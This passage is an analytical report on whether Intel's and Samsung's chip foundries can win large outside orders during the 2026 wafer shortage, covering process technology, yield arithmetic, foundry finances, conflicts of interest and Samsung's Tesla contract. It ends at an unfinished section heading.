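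Pat Gelsinger reopened the foundry in 2021 and promised five new processes in four years. The fourth was 20A, which Intel planned to use for a PC processor called Arrow Lake. In September 2024 Intel cancelled 20A and had TSMC make those chips instead. Intel said 18A was going well enough to skip 20A, which is defensible as engineering, since 18A refines 20A and reuses most of the work. But an outside customer would have noticed that Intel had dropped a process from its public roadmap and could move its own product elsewhere much more easily than a customer with a finished 20A design could have.

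In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or drop its 14A process if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. Lip-Bu Tan, who had succeeded Gelsinger as chief executive, told employees that there would be "no more blank checks". Manufacturing Dive (2025) traces the change to the Gelsinger years, when Intel built capacity for customers who didn't come and the foundry lost billions of dollars. That September Zinsner, the finance chief, said Intel would build 14A capacity "when we know we've got the demand". He thought Intel was fairly unlikely to pay TSMC or another foundry to make its 14A products, but didn't rule it out.

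The warning was honest, and investors wanted to hear it, but it made customers harder to win. A chip designer needs years to prepare a product for a new process and wouldn't start if the process might be dropped for lack of customers, so each one had a reason to wait for another to sign.

### What 18A, 18A-P and 14A are

18A differs from Intel's earlier processes in the shape of the transistor and in how power reaches it.

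A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current through a channel on and off. In the previous design, the FinFET, the channel is an upright fin and the gate touches three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. The gate can therefore shut off the current more fully, so the transistor leaks less power when off and can run at a lower voltage. Intel's 18A uses gate-all-around transistors, but they give Intel no lead because TSMC's N2 and Samsung's SF2 use them too. A customer moving from N2 has already designed for them.

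The second change is backside power delivery. On an ordinary chip, the transistors sit at the bottom under more than a dozen layers of metal wiring, which carry both signals and power. For 18A, Intel builds the transistors and signal wires first, then bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer, grinds away almost all of the original silicon, and lays thick power wires on the exposed back. On a test chip that Intel described in 2023, backside power raised clock speed by about 6% and cut the drop in voltage on the way to the transistors by 30%. Moving the power wires to the back also leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel said in January 2026 that no one else was selling chips that combined the two features.

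18A-P has faster and less power-hungry transistors than 18A and can use the same circuit blocks. 14A, the next full generation, has second versions of 18A's transistor design and backside power wiring, with the wires connecting directly to each transistor. Intel plans to print some of 14A's layers with ASML's newest and most expensive lithography machines. It says it can also make 14A with older EUV machines without any change to customers' designs, which matters if the new machines arrive late.

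### Why backside power makes a design harder to bring over

Any change of foundry requires a new layout. Moving a design from TSMC's N3 or N2 to Intel's 18A also requires a new power network, because N3 and N2 deliver power from the front of the chip and 18A delivers it from the back. Engineers who have spent years learning where to put power lines among the signal lines have to plan that network from scratch. Suppliers of licensed blocks must do the same, and blocks that handle fast signals or precise voltages take the longest to redo.

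Heat is a larger worry for accelerators. On an ordinary chip, the silicon under the transistors spreads heat sideways, away from the busiest circuits. Intel grinds most of that silicon away, so hot spots get hotter. Designers may have to spread out the busiest cores or run them more slowly, which loses some of the speed gain.

Finding faults also gets harder. Engineers normally look for bad transistors by shining infrared light through the back of a chip, but on 18A, metal on that side blocks the light. Intel has developed other methods for its own products, but a new customer has to learn them while debugging its first chips.

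After the first move, a buyer that wants Intel as a second source would still have to keep two layouts that differ in their basic plan and make each improvement to the chip twice.

These costs should shrink over time. TSMC is adding backside power in A16, the process after N2, so accelerator designers will have to learn the technique whichever foundry they choose. 14A is also closer to A16 than 18A is, because 14A and A16 both connect the power wires directly to the transistors. The costs are therefore highest for a company moving an N3 or N2 design to 18A-P now, during the shortage, and much lower for one choosing a foundry for a new chip in 2029.

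18A also packs transistors less tightly than N2. In early 2025, TechInsights estimated about 238 million transistors per square millimetre for 18A's densest logic and 313 million for N2's. A block made only of that logic would need about 30% more area on 18A. The difference is smaller for a whole accelerator, which also contains a lot of memory and larger, faster transistors, but any extra area raises the cost of each die and lowers its yield.

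### Where each process stands

| Process | Design kit | Intel's own products | Outside customers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18A | Complete | In volume: laptop chips and the Xeon 6+ server processor | No product known to be in use |
| 18A-P | Version 1.0 since the end of 2025 | Risk production since June 2026; next Xeon to follow | One signed customer, unnamed; Socionext also plans to develop chips on it |
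| 14A | Version 0.9 since October 2026 | Risk production in the second half of 2027, volume in 2028 | Evaluation only |

Intel has improved its execution on 18A a good deal within a year. In January, Tan said yields were on plan but still below where he wanted them. By Intel's April call, yields were ahead of the company's projections. Intel says 18A output rose by more than half between the first and second quarters of 2026. It also has a product in volume production on 18A, which it never had on 20A.

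18A-P is the process an outside buyer can use soonest. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Tan was considering whether to stop offering 18A to new outside customers and focus entirely on 14A. Intel delivered the final 18A-P design kit within six months of that report and took another eleven months to sign the customer Tan announced in November.

The 14A dates in the table are for Intel's own chips, and Intel has published none for outside customers' chips. *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (LaPedus, 2026) quotes John Vinh of the investment bank KeyBanc, who expects mass production in the second half of 2028. An outside customer would probably reach mass production after that, since its engineers started later and had less access to the factory.

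Intel's statements about 14A customers became weaker in April and stronger again in September. In January, Intel expected "firm supplier decisions" between the middle of 2026 and the middle of 2027. In April, it expected "early design commitments" in the same period. In September, Zinsner said Intel had "conviction" that outside customers would come (van Gerven, 2026, *Intel signals external customer wins for 14A foundry process*). Blackwood (2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*) found no new high-volume 14A customer in the October results. More than five months of the twelve-month period have now passed without one being named.

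### What a 70% yield would mean

Tan said in Austin on 18 November that 18A yield was "now at 70%" but, as Rojas notes, did not say which measure of yield he meant. The number could describe working dies on a wafer or finished chips after packaging, for one product or averaged across several. It could also count only chips that meet every target, or include those that Intel sells as cheaper models with some cores switched off.

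The size of the die matters most. With the simple yield formula, a yield $Y$ on a die of area $A$ implies a defect density of

$$D_0 = \frac{-\ln Y}{A}$$

and this table works out what follows from 70% if Tan was talking about dies of different sizes. The last column assumes, as before, enough spare cores that only defects in 2 cm² of the large die are fatal.

| Die that the 70% describes | Implied $D_0$ | Yield, 1 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die | Yield, 8 cm² die with spare cores |
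|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm² | 0.71 | 49% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1 cm² | 0.36 | 70% | 6% | 49% |
| 2 cm² | 0.18 | 84% | 24% | 70% |
| 8 cm² | 0.045 | 96% | 70% | 91% |

The second row is the most likely, because the main 18A die in Panther Lake is a little over 1 cm². In that case, a wafer gives about 450 good small dies but only four good accelerator dies without spares, or 31 with them. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a plausible figure for a mature TSMC process, a wafer would give 29 good accelerator dies without spares and 52 with them.

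The formula probably understates Intel's yield for an 8 cm² chip. Allowing for clustered defects, with $c = 3$, raises the estimate from 6% to 12%. Some of the 30% of chips that fail will also do so for reasons unrelated to area, such as running too slowly. If these make up a third of the failures, accounting for them alone also raises the estimate to about 12%.

Losses of that second kind have been large on 18A. In September 2024 Intel put its defect density below 0.40 per cm², which by the formula means a yield of at least 67% for a 1 cm² die. Reuters later reported that only about 5% of the Panther Lake chips Intel was printing at the end of that year met its specifications, and about 10% by the summer of 2025. Intel disputed the numbers, and one of Reuters' sources said Intel could claim a higher yield by counting chips that missed some performance targets. Even if the true figures were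 several times higher, particles on the wafer can't have been the main problem. Getting a design to run at the right speed and power on a given process takes work, and an outside customer would have to do that work for its own chip even after Intel has done it for Panther Lake.

KeyBanc's estimate was higher than Tan's. In August it put 18A's yield at 85%, up from 65% a quarter earlier, and the yield of TSMC's N2 at 90%. Yields seem unlikely to have fallen 15 points between August and November while Intel's costs kept improving, so either KeyBanc was too optimistic or the two figures measure different things. If 85% were right for a 1 cm² die, the 8 cm² die would yield 27%.

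None of the 18A products now on sale settles whether Intel can make large accelerator dies at an acceptable yield. The Xeon 6+ has up to 288 cores, but Intel spreads them over twelve small dies. A hyperscaler could split an accelerator the same way, and Intel could join the pieces with its own EMIB packaging. At the defect density in the table's second row, a wafer would give about 150 good dies of 2 cm², enough for 37 accelerators with four dies each. The same wafer would give four accelerators if each used a single large die. A buyer that insists on one large die should want to see Intel's results from a test chip of that size rather than rely on a CEO's remark at a conference.

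### What the foundry earns and loses

| Quarter | Foundry revenue | From outside customers | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $4.5 billion | $222 million | $2.5 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $5.4 billion | $174 million | $2.4 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $5.8 billion | $293 million | $2.1 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $6.7 billion | about $0.4 billion (estimate) | $1.9 billion |

The first three rows come from Intel's earnings calls. For the third quarter, the foundry's revenue comes from Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) and its loss from Hsiao. The outside share is estimated from Blackwood's figures, which show $6.3 billion of sales between Intel's own divisions, nearly all of them wafers.

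Much of the increase in outside revenue since the second quarter of 2025, when it was only $22 million, came from accounting. Intel sold a majority of Altera that September, so the wafers it was already making for Altera began to count as outside sales. Intel attributed the $222 million at the end of 2025 to this change and to US government projects. The rise since then is more interesting, but Intel hasn't broken it down, and some of it may be packaging.

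The foundry's losses are falling steadily, from 56% of its revenue to 28% in three quarters, almost entirely because it is making Intel's own chips more cheaply. LaPedus puts its total losses from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026 at $28 billion, so by September they were about $30 billion. In May 2025 Zinsner said the foundry could break even during 2027 with outside revenue in the low to mid single-digit billions of dollars a year. Its outside revenue is now somewhat more than $1 billion a year.

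The foundry can reach break-even mostly on Intel's own products, so its survival depends less on outside orders than it did in July 2025. That lowers a customer's risk of ending up on an abandoned process, but it also gives Intel less reason to offer hyperscalers generous terms.

Intel's investment plans changed just as quickly. It spent $17.7 billion on capital projects in 2025, and in January it planned to spend the same or slightly less in 2026. By April it planned to match its 2025 spending, and by July it planned to spend more than $20 billion in 2026 and "significantly above" that in 2027. KeyBanc believes Intel has raised some of its equipment orders by 30% to 40%.

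To help pay for this, Intel sold new shares in August. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) gives the amount as $20 billion, and Blackwood gives $23 billion. The difference is probably the extra 15% of shares that the banks running a sale can usually buy. The larger sum would cover about two and a half years of foundry losses at the rate of the past four quarters. Customers who worry that Intel will run out of money halfway through a project would find this more reassuring than any promise about its roadmap.

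### Intel's own chips want the same factories

Intel can't make enough server processors for its own customers. Tan said in January that he was disappointed not to meet demand, and said so again on 29 October. In between, Intel's data-centre revenue grew at its fastest rate in 15 years, reaching $7.3 billion in the third quarter, 78% more than a year before.

Martin reports three causes that Tan gave in October. Yields and production times on Intel 3, the process for most current Xeons, still need work. Substrates for EMIB are in short supply across the industry. Earlier that month, an explosion killed two workers and shut an Intel factory in Israel that makes older server chips.

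Intel also has a strong financial reason to serve itself first. In the second quarter its data-centre group kept 40% of its revenue as operating profit after paying the foundry for wafers. If the Xeons from one wafer sell for $100,000, Intel earns $40,000 on top of whatever the foundry makes. If an outside customer instead buys the wafer for $20,000, about what the data-centre group pays, the foundry makes the same profit, but Intel as a whole makes $40,000 less. The outsider would have to pay $60,000 to make up the difference, which no foundry customer does. The real numbers will differ, but not by enough to close the gap while Xeons are in short supply.

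Intel's own Xeons don't yet compete directly with outside orders for wafers, because the Xeon shortage is mostly on Intel 3 and older processes that hyperscalers don't want for their own chips. That will change with 18A-P, which Intel plans to use for the next Xeon. The two already compete in packaging. Current Xeons use EMIB, as Microsoft's Azure chips will, and both need the same scarce substrates. KeyBanc estimates that Intel's EMIB-T assembly now yields 98% but the substrates it needs yield only 60% to 70%, so the substrates limit output.

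A weak PC market could free some of Intel's 18A capacity for outside customers. Intel expects PC chip revenue to fall by 20% between the third and fourth quarters and the slowdown to last until at least mid-2027. Most of its 18A wafers so far have gone into laptop chips. Some of the lines making those chips could in principle switch to an outside customer's 18A-P design, but they can also make the Xeon 6+, and Tan has called more Xeon supply an immediate priority.

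Intel is responding by adding capacity for both. It has also freed wafers for server chips by buying more of the silicon for its PC chips from outside foundries, mainly TSMC. Outsourcing helps Intel's customers but doesn't increase the world's supply. If Intel made room for a hyperscaler's accelerator by moving laptop chips to TSMC, some other TSMC customer would get fewer wafers.

Customers are evidently aware of the problem. Zinsner said in September that they had moved on from studying data to asking "how much capacity can I get?" Customers who ask that have probably decided that the process is good enough to consider, but they need a contract that guarantees capacity, with a penalty larger than the extra profit Intel would make by using that capacity for Xeons. The 2018 shortage is the best evidence of what happens without such a guarantee.

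### Relying on a competitor

Unlike TSMC, Intel competes with many of the companies it wants as customers. It sells processors against AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and it is preparing its own data-centre GPU. A customer has to give its foundry the complete layout of its next product, along with the volumes it hopes to sell, many months before launch. Even if Intel never misuses this information, it has to convince the customer's engineers and lawyers that it won't.

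Hyperscalers have more reason to worry about Intel favoring its own products when they order server CPUs than when they order accelerators. Intel sells few accelerators, so it would gain little by disadvantaging Google's TPU or Microsoft's Maia. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design Arm-based server CPUs to use in place of Intel's Xeons, so Intel would be making chips that reduce its own sales. This hardly matters during a shortage, when Intel can sell every Xeon it makes, but it would matter afterwards.

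Intel has also given the design partners a reason for caution by expanding its own business designing custom chips for other companies. That business competes with Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, through which most hyperscalers would bring a chip to Intel. Its revenue nearly tripled in a year and had already passed an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of 2025. Tan said in July that it would grow from networking into computing "and eventually accelerators". A cloud company without a strong design partner may like getting design, wafers and packaging from one supplier, but Broadcom is less likely to welcome that.

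Since 2024 Intel has reported the finances of its foundry and product businesses separately, so that the foundry charges the product business something like market prices. In September 2024 it also announced a plan to turn the foundry into a subsidiary with its own board. These steps make favouritism easier to notice, but Intel still owns both businesses, and the government's warrant discourages a full separation. Intel has had more success with the complaint about its design kits, and said in January that customers now regard them as industry standard.

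The worry has not kept rivals away altogether. Nvidia became an Intel shareholder, and KeyBanc believes that Intel has won work from both Nvidia and AMD, though LaPedus points out that this may be only packaging. Most large chip companies buy something from a competitor, usually because the supplier is clearly better or because they have no choice. For now, Intel depends on customers having no choice.

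### From waiting for orders to building first

In autumn 2025, Intel's policy was to add 14A capacity only after it had orders. It has since committed to high-volume production without announcing any outside customers.

Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly filing for January to March, still listed a pause or cancellation of 14A as a risk, but the demand that would prevent one now included Intel's own products as well as outside customers. On the April call, Tan said Intel had moved more of its own future chips to 14A, partly to control its supply while advanced wafers were scarce. Intel committed to the 2028 ramp during the second quarter and told investors in July.

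Intel's decision is better described as a change of policy that the shortage made possible, though Intel can say it kept its rule because its own products provide the demand. In 2025, Intel could have bought wafers for its future products from TSMC if 14A had failed to pay for itself. Once TSMC's newest processes were full, that was no longer a safe alternative, and a factory for Intel's own chips became easier to justify. The other reason was equipment, which takes so long to arrive that a company planning for 2028 has to order it in 2026, as van Gerven explains. Customers could not study a near-final design kit until October, so waiting for them would have delayed Intel by a year or more.

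For a hyperscaler, this removes most of the risk that held customers back in July 2025, since Intel now has its own reasons to finish 14A. But there may not be room for its orders, because Intel is sizing its first 14A lines mainly for products it knows it will make. Intel may have to order more tools before it can supply a customer that signs late in 2027.

### Equity stakes and prepayments

On 1 December 2026, Intel CFO Zinsner told a UBS conference that some foundry customers were considering investing in Intel. EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026) reports that he didn't name them, and that Intel has already raised about $7 billion from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Shilov's *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (2026) reports that prepayments are also under consideration. The customers want to secure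 future capacity, and Zinsner added, "We do not need to raise money."

If Intel doesn't need the money, the point of such a deal is commitment, and shares commit the buyer much less than a prepayment does. A shareholder can sell its shares and has no obligation to order chips. Nvidia invested $5 billion without committing to have Intel make its GPUs. At November's share price, the same sum would buy less than 2% of Intel, too little to give an investor much say over who gets wafers.

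Owning Intel shares could let a cautious buyer recover part of what it spent on ordering early, because the share price should rise if its order helps establish Intel as a second foundry. In a 2012 precedent, Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought stakes in ASML to speed up its work on new lithography machines, and all three later bought the machines. But they had no other supplier, whereas Intel's customers can wait for TSMC.

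A large prepayment, or a share purchase tied to a minimum number of wafers, would be much stronger evidence of an outside order than a share purchase alone. Intel would have to record a prepayment as a liability until it delivered the chips, so one made before the end of December should first appear in the annual accounts it publishes early in 2027.

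## What stands between Samsung's foundry and large outside orders?

Samsung's foundry has lost several large chip designers as customers, whereas Intel still has to persuade such companies to place a first order. Qualcomm, Nvidia and Google all had Samsung make important chips within the past six years, then moved those product lines to TSMC.

### First with a new transistor

In June 2022 Samsung began making 3 nm chips with gate-all-around transistors, a design that Intel and TSMC adopted about three years later. Its first customer was reportedly a Chinese designer of cryptocurrency-mining chips. These chips are small and repeat one simple circuit many times, so they tolerate a poor process better than almost any other product. Samsung planned to use an improved version of the process for its own flagship phone chip, the Exynos 2500. Korean press reports in 2024 put the yield at around 20%,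 and Samsung launched the Galaxy S25 phones in early 2025 with Qualcomm processors made by TSMC.

The 4 nm process did more damage because Samsung had a major customer to lose. Samsung made Qualcomm's flagship phone chip for 2022, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, at a yield that Korean reports put at about 35%, half of TSMC's on a comparable process. Within six months of the launch, Qualcomm announced a TSMC-made version with nearly the same design and said its processor and graphics cores used up to 30% less power. This gave other chip designers a rare direct comparison of the two foundries.

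Nvidia had Samsung make its 2020 gaming GPUs at 8 nm and went back to TSMC for the 2022 generation. Google used Samsung for four generations of the Tensor chip in its Pixel phones and switched to TSMC in 2025. Google is reportedly considering Samsung for part of a TPU, and it has recent experience of how much speed and battery life a product loses with Samsung's processes.

Samsung's foundry was left with factories it couldn't fill. It has lost billions of dollars every year since 2022, according to *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026).

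### The 2 nm process

| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Known product |
|---|---|---|
| SF2, first generation | In volume production since late 2025 | Exynos 2600 phone processor |
| SF2P, second generation | Volume production due to start this quarter | Exynos 2700 phone processor |
| SF2P+, third generation | Going into the new fab in Taylor, Texas | Tesla chips, reportedly |

SF2 is a modest step beyond Samsung's second 3 nm process, with what Samsung says is 5% more speed, 8% better power efficiency and 5% less area. TechInsights estimated SF2's densest logic at 231 million transistors per square millimetre, against 313 million for TSMC's N2, so a block made only of that logic would need about a third more area at Samsung. Intel's 18A is about as dense as SF2.

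Samsung has one advantage over Intel for a buyer that wants to move an existing TSMC design. SF2 delivers power from the front of the chip, as N3 and N2 do, so engineers can keep the general plan of the power network and don't have to learn to cool and debug a chip with metal on its back. Samsung plans backside power only for a later version. Its engineers have also worked with gate-all-around transistors longer than anyone else's, but after four years Samsung still doesn't have a reputation for good yields.

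Samsung's next full generation, 1.4 nm, is further away than Intel's 14A. Samsung first planned it for 2027, but a Tom's Hardware headline puts it at 2029. According to a summary by S&P Global (2026), Samsung's managers said in the spring that the 1.4 nm roadmap was on track, presumably meaning the later date. A hyperscaler choosing a foundry for a chip due in 2028 or 2029 can therefore consider Intel's 14A and TSMC's A16 and A14, but Samsung's option would be an improved 2 nm process.

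### Why reported yields disagree

Samsung doesn't publish yields. The available figures come from newspapers and analysts, and most don't name a chip. Early in 2025, Korean press reports put the yield in trial production of the Exynos 2600 at about 30%. That summer KeyBanc estimated Samsung's 2 nm yield at 40%, compared with 55% for Intel's 18A and 65% for TSMC's N2. In July 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) cited a market assumption that 2 nm yield had passed 60%. Five weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put the reported yield near 55%.

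Both 2026 figures could be right, even though yields don't normally fall in the middle of a ramp. If a line has 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 61% for a 1 cm² die and 55% for a 1.2 cm² die, so a slightly bigger chip would explain the whole gap. The gap could also come from measuring different versions of the process, since SF2 and SF2P were both running by the summer, or from averaging over all wafers in one figure and only the best batches in the other. As with Intel's 70%, the figures may also differ in whether they count chips that work but miss their speed target.

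The people who leak yields also have a stake in the figures. A customer negotiating a price gains from a low yield, and a Samsung supplier or shareholder gains from a high one. Nam's 60% is what the market already assumed, not a measurement, and Nam treats the news that Tesla's AI5 chip would use the process as support for it.

For an accelerator, the difference between a 55% and a 60% yield hardly matters, because both are low. If these yields are for a phone chip of about 1 cm², they imply 0.5 to 0.6 defects per square centimetre. An 8 cm² die with enough spare cores that defects are fatal in only 2 cm² of it would then yield 30% to 37%, or 19 to 24 good dies per wafer. The same design would yield 31 good dies per wafer on Intel's 18A, if Tan's 70% also describes a small chip, and 52 on a mature process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

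Samsung would have to charge $11,000 to $13,500 per wafer to match the cost per good accelerator die of a $30,000 TSMC wafer. In 2025 it was reportedly offering wafers at $20,000. A buyer short of accelerators would care more about the lost output than the price, since it would need more than twice as many wafers for the same number of chips. As with Intel, the estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the phone chips will have failed for being too slow.

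On Samsung's October earnings call, Kang Seok-chae, a vice-president of the foundry, listed stabilising 2 nm yields among the tasks ahead, according to 김 and 이 (2026), in *삼성전자 “파운드리 2나노 수주 과제 전년 대비 2배 이상 증가”*. Qualcomm also seems to consider yield unresolved. In September it was discussing 2 nm production with Samsung, but price, yield and the tuning of the process were all unsettled, as Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*. Qualcomm had still not agreed terms, although it has as strong a reason as any customer to return to Samsung, since it needs small dies and buys from TSMC, which is oversubscribed.

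### Tesla

On 28 July 2025 Samsung disclosed a foundry contract worth $16.5 billion that runs to the end of 2033. It didn't name the customer, but Elon Musk did within hours. He wrote that the Taylor fab would make AI6, a Tesla chip for cars, robots and AI training. He added that $16.5 billion was a minimum and that actual output was likely to be several times higher. Samsung had also agreed to let Tesla's staff help improve efficiency on the production line, an unusual concession from a foundry.

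Both sides had particular reasons to sign. Samsung already made Tesla's previous chip, AI4, so the engineers knew each other. Samsung also needed a customer for its unfinished fab at Taylor. Construction there had stalled through 2024 and into 2025, reportedly because Samsung had no committed customers and because yields on the process meant for the fab were poor.

The contract would bring in about $2.75 billion a year if spread over the six years from late 2027, when AI6 should reach volume. That is roughly a fifth of the foundry's current revenue. At $20,000 a wafer, the whole contract would pay for 825,000 wafers, or about 11,500 a month.

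When the contract was announced, Musk said TSMC would make AI5, the chip before AI6. By October 2025 he was saying both companies would make it. TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025) reported that Samsung's version would use 2 nm at Taylor. TSMC's version reportedly uses 3 nm. Tesla thus became the best-known company to split one current AI chip between the two foundries.

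In April 2026 Musk announced that Tesla had taped out AI5 to both TSMC and Samsung, saying the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". But Nam reports that Samsung spent the next three months fitting the design to its own process and reached tape-out in July. News of the July tape-out came from a Samsung engineer's LinkedIn post, which he deleted after newspapers picked it up. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) puts it several months behind the tape-out at TSMC.

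A photograph Musk had posted doesn't fit this account. It shows an AI5 chip stamped "KR 2613", which Nam reads as made in Korea in the thirteenth week of 2026, at the end of March. A fab needs months to process a wafer after tape-out, so that chip can't have come from the July design. It may have been an earlier test version, or the stamp may record the place and date of packaging.

*Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Taylor fab had started ahead of schedule. *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (CNews, 2026) attributed the rush to Tesla's order for AI5 and AI6 and described the output as a trial run, still at the planning stage. The early start was probably trial production, since Tom's Hardware had said in August that it expected trial production by the end of 2026 and full production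 in 2027, and on the October call Samsung still listed Taylor's opening among its plans for the coming year. Samsung's engineers must get working samples, and Tesla must qualify them, before either company can say much about volume.

Tom's Hardware reports that volume production of AI6 has slipped by around six months to late 2027, and ties the delay to a late engineering run on Samsung's 2 nm line. The new date agrees with what Samsung told investors in October, that a new 2 nm product for a large, unnamed customer would enter volume production in the second half of 2027.

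A hyperscaler should learn more from AI5 than from any phone chip. Musk has said that the die takes up about half of the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which would make it a little over 4 cm². At 0.5 defects per square centimetre and without spare circuits, only about one in eight such dies would work. If Samsung can deliver AI5 in quantity in 2027, either its defect density is well below what the phone-chip yields imply, or Tesla's design tolerates a lot of defects. According to Liang, Tesla's delivery schedule depends on whether Taylor reaches competitive yields.

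Tesla's contract with Samsung is weaker evidence that a shortage sends buyers to Samsung, because Tesla signed it six months before TSMC named its own wafer supply as the main limit on AI. Tesla also hasn't settled on Samsung. Musk's companies have since become partners in Intel's 14A process for the planned Terafab.

### Logic, memory and packaging from one company

Samsung is the only company that makes both leading-edge logic and HBM and combines them in one package. In 2024 it told customers that ordering all three together could shorten total production time by about 20%, because companies would not have to ship parts to each other or argue about whose part caused a fault. In July 2024 Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, placed such an order for a 2 nm accelerator with Samsung's packaging.

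The shortage should have made Samsung's combined offer of wafers, packaging and memory much more attractive, since Samsung could in principle supply more of all three at once. But the attraction depends on memory, and a buyer doesn't need Samsung's foundry to use Samsung's HBM, because TSMC can package it beside a TSMC die. Combining the orders helps only if Samsung gives its foundry customers priority for HBM. Samsung has announced no such preference, and giving one would be expensive, since it could sell every stack to someone else. It might also draw scrutiny from competition regulators.

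Buyers' choices suggest they haven't much valued Samsung's combination of foundry and HBM, which TSMC doesn't make, so far. Apart from the Preferred Networks order, the known and rumoured business consists mostly of chips that don't use HBM. Groq's inference chip doesn't need it, nor do the server processors that AMD and Google have reportedly discussed with Samsung, and Tesla's AI chips for cars use ordinary memory.

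Inside Samsung, the combination has worked better. The company makes the base die of its HBM4 stacks at 4 nm in its own foundry, so each stack it sells brings the foundry some work. Samsung attributed the foundry's better third quarter to HBM4 base dies and to advanced-process sales to outside customers. Base dies may also give hyperscalers a way to try Samsung's foundry. Memory makers are starting to offer base dies that a customer can adapt, for instance by moving part of an accelerator's memory controller into them. A hyperscaler that ordered such a stack from Samsung could judge the foundry by how well it made some of the hyperscaler's own logic, without moving its accelerator there. Samsung says it is concentrating on the next generation of base dies and, in packaging, on stacking dies.

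### What competes with the foundry inside Samsung

Samsung's memory business makes so much money that the foundry can look like a distraction. The chip division had an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) on revenue of 147.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Baburajan (2026), in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion*, calculates a margin of about 72%. Memory alone earned about 110 trillion won, according to the headline of 고 (2026), *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*, which is about 25 times the foundry's revenue in the previous quarter.

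Suppose a manager can use a team and a budget either to raise memory profit by 1% or to win foundry customers. The 1% is worth 1.1 trillion won a quarter, about $820 million. To match that at a 20% operating margin, which Samsung's foundry has not come near lately, the foundry would need $4.1 billion of extra revenue a quarter, more than doubling its size. Samsung's managers may still want a foundry for the years when memory prices collapse, as they regularly do, but each quarter of memory profits like the last one makes the foundry harder to justify.

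Samsung's foundry and memory businesses mostly use separate production lines, but they compete for land, clean rooms, EUV machines and the people who install them. Tom's Hardware describes Samsung's largest site, at Pyeongtaek in South Korea, as busy with memory. Samsung has brought forward equipment installation in one building there and is reviving construction of another because of AI memory demand. Samsung also told investors in October that it was having trouble getting chipmaking equipment on time and that a shortage in 2028 was unavoidable, according to the headline of another article that 김 and 이 link to. With equipment that scarce, sending a machine to Texas for Tesla may leave a memory line without one.

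The same profits protect the foundry. Samsung can pay for Taylor without selling shares or waiting for a customer's prepayment, which Intel could not have done a year ago. Samsung doesn't report the foundry's profit separately, and Tom's Hardware argues that this has given the unit years of support that an independent foundry would not have had. A customer has little reason to fear that Samsung will run out of money halfway through its project. But it also can't see from the accounts how much the foundry is losing, or whether Samsung is becoming less willing to cover the losses.

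Pay is the other source of strain. Samsung's largest union held the first strike in the company's history in July 2024, though Samsung said production continued as normal. In September 2025 its rival SK Hynix agreed to pay out a tenth of its operating profit in bonuses, which gave Samsung's engineers a point of comparison. Samsung has since introduced a special performance bonus. In June 2026, *삼성 파운드리·LSI 흑자전환 난망···경영진도 보수적으로 본다* (고, 2026) listed the bonus, slow restructuring and immature technology among the reasons the foundry would keep losing money.

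If Samsung's foundry engineers share in the memory business's profits, the foundry's costs rise while its sales don't. Otherwise, the best of them have a reason to ask for a transfer to memory or leave for SK Hynix. Either way, a customer that needs Samsung's engineers to spend a year tuning the process for its chip has to compete for them with a memory business that makes 25 times as much money.

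### The latest results

Samsung said its foundry's revenue and profitability improved substantially in the third quarter of 2026. It expects foundry sales to grow by at least 10% in the fourth quarter, helped by the Exynos 2700 and by volume production of a 4 nm AI processor for a large customer.

The foundry probably still loses money. If the chip division earned 106.5 trillion won and memory earned about 110 trillion, the rest of the division lost about 3.5 trillion, or $2.6 billion. That loss covers both the foundry and System LSI, which designs the Exynos chips, and Samsung doesn't divide it between them. Because the 110 trillion is rounded, the loss could easily be half a trillion won higher or lower. The combined loss is still comparable with the $1.9 billion that Intel's foundry lost in the same quarter.

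That falls short of the expectations Farooqui reported in early June, of a foundry profit in the third quarter. Samsung's own managers seem to have been more accurate. Later in June, 고 reported that they doubted the foundry would make a profit even in 2027 and had hinted at 2028.

Samsung's foundry market share showed no sign of recovery up to the middle of the year. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's figures for the second quarter, when Samsung's foundry revenue rose 1.8% from the first quarter, TSMC's rose 12.1% and SMIC's rose 20%. Samsung's share therefore slipped to 5.9%, barely ahead of SMIC, which lacks access to the most advanced tools.

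TrendForce attributes the 1.8% revenue growth partly to higher prices for processes at 5 nm and below, and partly to new orders such as HBM base dies. Since revenue barely grew even with both, the rest of Samsung's foundry business must have been flat or shrinking.

### Has the shortage turned the business round?

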